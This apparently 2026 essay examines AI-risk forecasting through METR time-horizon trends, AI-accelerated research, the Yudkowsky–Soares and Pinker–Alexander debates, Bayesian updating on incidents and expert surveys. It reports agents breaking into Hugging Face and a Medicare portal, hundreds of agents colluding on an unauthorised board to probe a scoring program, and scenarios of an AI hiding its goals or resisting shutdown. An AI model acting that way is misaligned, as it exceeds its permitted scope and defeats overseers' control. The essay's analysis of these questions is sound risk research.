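His point about the level is strong, but his point about growth depends on using the 80% threshold. When METR's type of curve is fitted to OpenAI's two task ranges, the 80% length barely rises, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 50% length, however, rises from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, doubling every five months. The curve is crude because it is fitted to only two points, and the 80% lengths lie far outside the data. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if agents now finish many longer jobs but keep failing at some short ones. If the 50% length kept doubling every five months, agents would reach month-long research tasks around the middle of 2029, two years later than in the middle row of the table.

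In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research direction was worth choosing.

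### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All the dates so far assume a constant growth rate. If AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, each generation could speed up the next, and the trend would steepen. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation published on 5 November. METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

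The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

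Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That drop fits Naam's suggestion that much of Anthropic's acceleration in public data came from catching up with its rivals. METR also cautions that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

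Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

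Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation, which the company meets when capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Before its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, believes that it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's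 July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Cotra argues that a twofold speed-up in AI progress implies a far larger increase in effective research labour. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each contributed half of the old pace and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must increase by a factor of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

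In a poll on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said the company's newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to her own estimate of ten, but she warns that her estimate could be much too high or too low. METR considers the staff's answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Cotra writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

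Tests of AI working alone offer less support for such a fast loop. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A human improvement of 1% costs roughly $2,500. These models are older than those behind METR's November findings, and Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, which can save a lot of time even if it makes no discoveries on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

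The evidence is good enough to take the 89-day row of the table seriously, at least for tasks that a computer can mark. A forecast of superintelligence within a year needs much more, because the acceleration has to be real, be mostly due to AI, compound, and carry over to work that requires judgement. The last of these conditions has the least support so far.

### How earlier extrapolations have fared

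Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached about three and a half hours by March 2026. Doubling every four months would have brought them to about nine and a half. METR measured at least 16 hours, more than four times the slower projection.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, erred in the other direction. It had AI systems completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. If METR's figure of 16 hours doubles every four months, it reaches only about 64 hours in November 2026, or a week and a half of work. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long when measured against real research tasks, though *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark and real-world lengths could differ a lot. The team has since revised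 its forecasts.

AI research, however, may be speeding up faster than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, puts the twofold speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The scenario can therefore look too fast or too slow depending on which of its predictions a reader checks.

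For the kind of tasks METR measures, a doubling time of seven months now looks out of date, and four months is a reasonable central value. Forecasts for real work should start from a much shorter time horizon and allow for slower growth. Surveys of experts and crowds put human-level AI anywhere from a few years to several decades away, which is another reason to keep the range wide.

### Why a faster trend doesn't favour doom or abundance

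Suppose new measurements showing longer AI time horizons persuade a forecaster to raise her estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2036 from 30% to 60%. If she thinks superintelligence would have a 10% chance of soon causing extinction and a 30% chance of soon bringing abundance, her forecast of extinction by about that date rises from 3% to 6%, and her forecast of abundance from 9% to 18%. Both double, but abundance remains three times as likely as extinction, because longer time horizons are about as probable in a world where superintelligence turns out well as in one where it turns out badly.

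Speed could still affect the outcome indirectly, because faster progress leaves researchers less time to solve alignment and governments less time to respond. A forecaster who finds this persuasive should raise her 10% estimate. How far depends on how much of the alignment problem remains unsolved, and to judge that she needs evidence about how AI systems behave.

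## Alignment tests, incidents and arguments as evidence of how it would turn out

The forecaster who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of causing extinction should raise that figure only for evidence that is more probable if superintelligence would end badly than if it would go well. Suppose she reads that an AI agent has broken out of a test. If she thinks such an event is twice as probable in the bad case, the likelihood ratio is 2, and her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If she thinks it is only 1.1 times as probable, she ends at 11%. Two people who both start at 10% and agree on every fact about the event can therefore end seven points apart because they disagree about the likelihood ratio.

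To choose a ratio, she needs some idea of what she would see in each case. The best-known account of the bad case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The book's first premise is that intelligence is humanity's special power, so machines with more of it could have more power than people. The second is that developers don't understand the minds they are producing. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves better, but techniques for looking inside the model can't yet show why it takes one action rather than another. The commentator S.K. summarizes these premises and the next two in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*.

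Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a machine can steer the world towards a particular state better than people can, without having any human-like parts. Stockfish, a chess program, steers games towards checkmate. They write that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* makes the related argument, for readers who picture a superintelligence as a very good chatbot, that many future systems will plan and pursue goals in the real world.

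The fourth premise is that these goals will at best loosely match what the developers wanted. A common analogy is with evolution, which favoured people who had children but still produced people who use contraception. Those people understand the evolutionary function of sex but don't adopt it as their own goal.

The argument then relies on instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's premises also use. Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, lists the intermediate aims that nearly any goal is supposed to produce: staying switched on, protecting the goal from alteration, acquiring resources and becoming more capable. People use resources and can switch machines off. A superintelligence indifferent to them would therefore have a reason to get rid of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would succeed. They also think humanity gets only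 one attempt, because researchers can practise on AIs too weak to take over but will find out whether their methods work on a stronger one only when it is strong enough to kill everyone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that the book offers vague theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. Their complaint has merit, because a story can show that events are possible without showing that they are probable. But the company's critics say its work will destroy the world, so its founders have an obvious interest in rejecting that claim.

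### Pinker's objections and Alexander's answers

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against such scenarios since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). When Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker declined, saying that debates reward zingers. He instead gave his reasons in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander answered with an open letter, and Pinker replied at length in November.

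Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument only requires this trend to continue until AI passes people. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. He also mentions a 2017 parody paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity either. A snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any standard.

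Alexander has the stronger case on capability in this exchange. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making elementary mistakes, and they did stop. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated language models, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argues that no AI will forecast the weather or the stock market much further ahead than people can, because small measurement errors in chaotic systems grow until the forecast is useless. Another replies that speed can make up for poor foresight, as in fusion reactors, where fairly simple control systems react fast enough to hold in place a plasma that would otherwise fly apart within milliseconds. An AI with limited knowledge would have to take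 more risks and would sometimes fail. That should make a forecaster less confident that it would win at the first attempt, though it doesn't follow that people would win.

Pinker also objects that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that happen to come together in humans. This works against science fiction villains, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would seek power because it is useful, even without a lust for it. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of their case makes sense only if machines become conscious, and that whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do. The chess program Stockfish is a problem for this view because it beats people whether or not it wants to. Anyone who makes this objection has to say which dangerous behaviour needs consciousness.

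Pinker's best argument, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, is that a system that made paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge. Defenders of the book answer that the AI would know exactly what people wanted but would not care. The two sides then disagree about testing. Developers can correct bad goals that show up in tests or refuse to deploy the system, as Pinker expects, but no test will reveal those goals in time if a capable AI can hide them until it has power.

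In one ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". It provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty, then in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons (quoted in Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Until the attack, people observe exactly what they would if alignment had been solved, so evidence of good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of one. Critics call such a story unfalsifiable, and before the attack it is. It could still be true, but nobody can claim test results, good or bad, as support for it.

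Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether people would stay in control of AI. According to Hollis Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker treats AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Readers of Understanding AI had a similar argument. One said people could cut the power. Another answered that AI may be running so much of the economy by then that switching it off would do enormous damage. A third thought competition would keep AI safe, since customers can drop a model that misbehaves and use rival models to catch it. This last argument is a serious reason to doubt extinction, but it depends on the rival models not cooperating with each other.

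In Robbins' account, Pinker also dismisses Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". He notes that Alexander has given figures from one in five to one in three. Those are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, which differ by a factor of two, as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would shift them. Any single incident with a smaller ratio would shift the odds by less than the width of Alexander's own range.

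### Which premises can today's evidence test?

| Premise | Evidence available now |
|---|---|
| AI can become more intelligent than people | Capability trends, which support it so far |
| Developers can't tell why a model acts as it does | Attempts to predict behaviour from a model's internal workings |
| Advanced AI will steer towards outcomes | The behaviour of today's agents |
| Its goals won't match what developers intended | Misbehaviour in tests and in use, though only by today's models |
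| Most goals give it a reason to remove people | Small cases of agents seeking access or resources, which are weak evidence |
| It would win, and people would get no second attempt | None before such a system exists |

Evidence for a premise raises the forecast probability of a bad outcome only if the premise is less likely to be true when superintelligence goes well. Longer time horizons and other signs that AI is getting better at pursuing goals don't meet this condition. Evidence of mismatched goals is much more informative, because such goals should be rarer or easier to correct if superintelligence is going to go well. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns mismatched goals.

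### The evidence from 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. The journalist Jesse Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

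The incident supports the premise about goals, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, since the agents gained access to computers that weren't theirs in order to raise a test score, with no sign that this required a desire for power. But Thorstad's objection still applies, because breaking into a company to do well in a test falls far short of disempowering humanity. The incident is also weak evidence against the hope that AIs will police each other, since hundreds of agents cooperated on something they had no permission to do. However, they all belonged to one developer, so it is poor evidence about competing companies' models.

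Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents include a hack of an Australian government website. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the agents ran. Ten thousand incidents in a million runs would be a failure rate of 1%, while in ten billion runs the rate would be one in a million. The rate matters less if one failure is enough to cause a disaster, but none of these incidents came close to that.

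In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) draws a different lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme. He considers the real danger mundane, and thinks the laboratories are making it worse by being preoccupied with a coming "machine god". If poor security is the cause, as he argues, such breaches should be about equally common whether or not superintelligence would end badly, and the likelihood ratio would be nearer 1.1 than 2.

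Developers' tests can also find problems before a release. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. This is a bad sign about the model, since OpenAI's newest system still had the same general kind of problem as the agents in July. OpenAI's conduct is more encouraging, because its test detected the problem and it accepted a commercial cost by shelving the model.

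Anthropic rates alignment risk in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, including those for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. These ratings are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but much less useful for forecasting superintelligence. A model can pose little risk because it has the aims its developer intended, or because it is too weak to do much damage if it doesn't. Only the first reason would be reassuring about a far more capable successor. Anthropic also has an interest in the ratings, which makes outside reviews such as METR's more valuable.

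The year's most hopeful result comes from a study in which automated alignment researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were given as targets. If that continues, alignment effort could grow along with the capability of the systems that need it. But ten is a small sample. A method that works 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten cases. The failures were also already known, and mitigating a failure may not eliminate it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about failures that nobody has noticed, which can't be set as targets.

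### Why one incident moves people in opposite directions

The economist Noah Smith raised his estimate of AI risk in early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that he had previously put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and of civilisational collapse at about 1%. His new figure for either was about 10%.

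Smith went from 1% to 10% because he realised that he had been thinking about the wrong danger. Moving that far on evidence alone would take a likelihood ratio of 11, which would be enormous for anything an AI agent did that winter, and he hadn't seen evidence that strong. His old figures were about a "god", an alien superintelligence with stable aims of its own, which he thought would have little reason to kill anyone. After seeing what agents could do, he expected a "genie" first, a very capable and autonomous system without settled aims, which someone could tell to design and release a virus. He asked Shapira to imagine COVID with a longer symptom-free period and a death rate of 90%.

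Smith says his view of the god is much the same as before, so his ratio on the narrower question of how superintelligence itself would turn out was about one, despite the tenfold rise in his headline figure. He also consulted several AI models, which began at 1.5% and reached 10% after he had "badgered" them. Their increase should count for very little, because he would probably have got them to 10% whatever the truth was.

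Smith raised his 10% estimate because of what people could do by misusing agents. Incidents in which agents go rogue on their own can have the opposite effect, and his interview with Shapira has a segment on why they lower p(doom). Such an incident shows that an agent misbehaved, but it also warns people while the damage is still small, so a forecaster has to consider both the incident and how people respond to it.

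Say she thinks an incident like July's had a 60% chance of happening if superintelligence would end badly and a 30% chance if it would go well. The ratio is 2, which raises her forecast of a bad outcome from 10% to 18%. She also thinks the chance of a strong response from companies and governments to such an incident is 30% if the outcome would be bad and 75% if it would be good. The probability of both the incident and a strong response is 18% in the bad case (60% × 30%) and 22.5% in the good case (30% × 75%). If the response is strong, the combined ratio is therefore 0.8, and her forecast ends at 8%, lower than before the incident. If the response is weak, the probabilities are 42% and 7.5%, the ratio is 5.6, and her forecast rises to 38%.

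With these made-up numbers, the response affects the forecast more than the break-in does. Someone impressed by the response and someone who thought it was mostly for show could revise their forecasts in opposite directions without either reasoning badly.

The actual response was mixed. Shapira lists much of it in the notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The largest AI companies made joint commitments at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, and a METR witness testified to the Senate about the incidents. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI agreed to give outside safety organisations access to its models. But the White House commitments are voluntary, and China rejected Amodei's call. A forecaster could reasonably decide that she would have expected roughly this response in either case, and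 leave her estimate close to what it was just after the incident.

Some people's forecasts don't change at all. Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator, told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that his p(doom) by 2050 is "literally zero", because AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and no single system can take control of the future. He expects far crazier incidents than the one at Hugging Face, so another like it would have a likelihood ratio near one for him. Even a ratio of a million would leave his forecast unchanged, because a million times zero is zero. He also gives a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for silicon by 2050, which many people would call doom.

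Telling the Future takes the incidents seriously but does not accept Evan Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. It is more concerned with what large numbers of agents could do in the next few years. This position is easier to defend than Narayanan's. The incidents are direct evidence about agents like those that caused them, but applying that evidence to superintelligence requires a further assumption.

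### Does evidence from weaker systems transfer?

Forecasts based on alignment tests and incidents assume that the behaviour of today's systems indicates how a superintelligence would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption when the behaviour is good. They argue that an AI that couldn't win a conflict with people has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, and would lose that reason once it could win.

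A forecaster who is unsure can include her doubt in the ratio. Imagine a serious alignment failure that, if evidence transfers, has an 80% chance of occurring in the bad case and a 20% chance in the good one. If evidence doesn't transfer, the failure has a 50% chance in both. She averages the two possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks transfer is:

| Chance that evidence transfers | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
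|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0% | 1 | 10% |

Someone who is certain that nothing transfers should stay at 10% after every incident and every successful test, because her forecast rests entirely on her prior and on theory. She couldn't consistently dismiss a model's good behaviour as irrelevant and then cite the July break-in as proof of coming disaster.

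A more careful position treats failures to control today's models as stronger evidence than successes. A student who fails an easy exam will probably fail a hard one, but passing the easy exam tells us much less about the hard one. Suppose developers have a 95% chance of keeping today's models under control if their methods would work on a superintelligence, and an 80% chance if their methods would fail. Success today is then 0.84 times as likely if the methods would fail as if they would work, which lowers a 10% forecast of failure with a superintelligence to 9%. Failure today is four times as likely, which raises the 10% forecast to 31%. This position is consistent, but successes should be far more common than failures, so a person who holds it has to lower her forecast slightly after every month without a failure, including the many that don't make the news.

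The July incident was also probably not an easy test of alignment. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, so the company wanted them to attack things, and a developer may take less care with a system that it doesn't consider dangerous. Both make failure more likely, even for a developer whose methods would work when it mattered. If the chance of failure for such a developer was 15% rather than 5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.3, and the forecast becomes 13%.

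Some optimists also think that evidence from current models applies only partly to later systems. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, the blogger segyges quotes a writer who came to believe that aligning current agents is "fairly straightforward" and may need only ordinary research over the next ten years. The writer adds that systems that keep learning or improve themselves will need methods that constantly adapt. Someone could share this optimism about today's models and still be unsure about superintelligence.

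Alexander's answer to Pinker gives some support for using one generation of AI models to predict the next. If the process that produced GPT-6 will also produce GPT-7 and GPT-8, the problems with each model are a reasonable guide to the problems with its successor. Researchers can check this by recording whether fixes still work on the next generation and whether tests on smaller models predicted how larger ones behaved. If fixes keep failing as models improve, a forecaster should raise her estimate of the risk from superintelligence, since that step is larger than any she has observed. If they keep working, she can give more weight to good test results. She would still have to allow for the change that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, when an AI first becomes able to win against humans, because no earlier generation will have had that ability.

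For July's incident, a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 seems reasonable when forecasting extinction by superintelligence, which would raise a 10% forecast to between 11% and 14%. The ratio should be higher for a forecast of serious harm from agents over the next few years, because the incident is much more direct evidence about that.

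## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A forecaster who now puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 11% and 14% can compare her figure with other people's estimates from similar evidence. Several organisations have collected such estimates since 2022. Median estimates from experts and superforecasters for extinction, or something close to it, range from about 0.1% to 25%. Much of that spread comes from whom the organisations asked and how they phrased the question.

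### Who has forecast what

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that 89 of the 169 participants were experts in AI or another field relevant to existential risk. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Everyone forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons and competed for prizes.

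The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they scored long-range forecasts by how well participants predicted each other's answers. This gives participants a reason to take the question seriously, but someone could win by correctly predicting the consensus of a group that is wrong.

Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, so their low estimate was partly due to doubt that AGI would arrive by then. Both groups answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

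AI Impacts, a research organisation, instead surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

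AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, so the figures were already 21 months old when people began to cite them. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the same median and reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

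The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by less than two points, so the doubling may overstate how much concern grew. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, which can make the median jump. If 51% of them answer 5% or less, the median can be 5%, but it rises to 10% if that share falls to 49% and the next common answer up is 10%. A few dozen people changing their minds could therefore have doubled the median.

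The most useful current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Superforecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2026 the Institute asked about AGI under a demanding definition: AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

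Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, the experts' median forecasts were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The panel answered a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so these forecasts don't reflect the break-in.

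The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has hardly moved since the 2022 tournament, rising from 2.13% to 2.4% over four years in which AI went from ChatGPT to systems that do hours of skilled work. The experts' figure has fallen from 12% to 5%. The Institute asked different experts this time, which probably explains more of the fall than changed minds do. In 2022, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

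In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028 (about 1,800 forecasters) and the first general AI system by October 2032 (about 1,900). The second date is about eighteen years earlier than the expert panel's. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the panel's version of AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every desk job. Self-selection probably explains another part, because people on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, and those who expect little from AI have less reason to answer this one.

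The forecasts in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which are made by AI systems, are close to the panel's. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best people at short-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions in which humans took the first two places and an AI took third. He calls the result a statistical dead heat between humans and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives an older comparison by Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Good Judgment's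 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to excited claims that AI is catching up, and recommends using human and AI forecasters together. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in objecting. Nobody has tested either kind of forecaster on events decades away.

| Exercise | When people answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
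|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Researchers 5% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Researchers 10% |
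| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | 2026 | Death of about a billion people by 2050 | AI forecasters below 5% |

### What distorts the numbers

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied, and roughly half of those who did put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only a third of the field, and the field's median would be well below 10%. Nobody knows whether worried researchers reply more often, but it would be surprising if interest in the subject had no effect on who replied.

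Interviews are even more prone to selection bias. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he himself finds absurdly high. SmartMania notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, as Palisade admits. The interviews help explain why these people hold their views, but they can't show how common those views are.

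The wording of a question can affect survey results even more than who replies. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction this century as a percentage, their median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. Most people have no settled opinion on such a question, so their answers depend on how it is asked.

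Experts are less easily swayed by how a question is framed, but it still affects their answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks.

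Surveys also set different thresholds for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. The Institute's experts gave 0.3% for the same year. Both groups could be right, because the MIT study's definition of catastrophe included anything that caused $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina cost), a million deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

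Even the Institute has misread its own question. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23%. The first version of its report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, so the answer doesn't reveal how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is. The Institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

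Asking about very small probabilities introduces additional errors. If 95% of respondents believe the risk is 0.1% and the other 5% misread the question and type 50%, the mean is 2.6%. The median is still 0.1%, but it can also be too high if enough respondents type 1% to mean "almost impossible" because they never use a smaller number.

A track record also can't easily show who is right about probabilities this low. Suppose a superforecaster gives each of a hundred events a 0.4% chance, and none happens. Good calibration would usually produce that result, but even if such events really happen 3% of the time, there is still a 5% chance that none of the hundred will. It therefore takes about a hundred such forecasts to begin to tell 0.4% from 3%, which is roughly the gap between the tournament's two groups.

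Experts' professional stakes can bias their view of AI risk in either direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the MIT study, reports that 269 of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years and that nine worked for a frontier AI company. People usually go into AI risk because they already think it serious, and it would be awkward for them to discover otherwise. Company employees have a stake in the opposite conclusion. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in one of the Palisade interviews, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

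The last distortion comes from forecasters reading each other's estimates. The briefing for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and some participants used Joseph Carlsmith's chain of premises with their own numbers. The experts' 3% therefore partly reflects forecasts made before the tournament.

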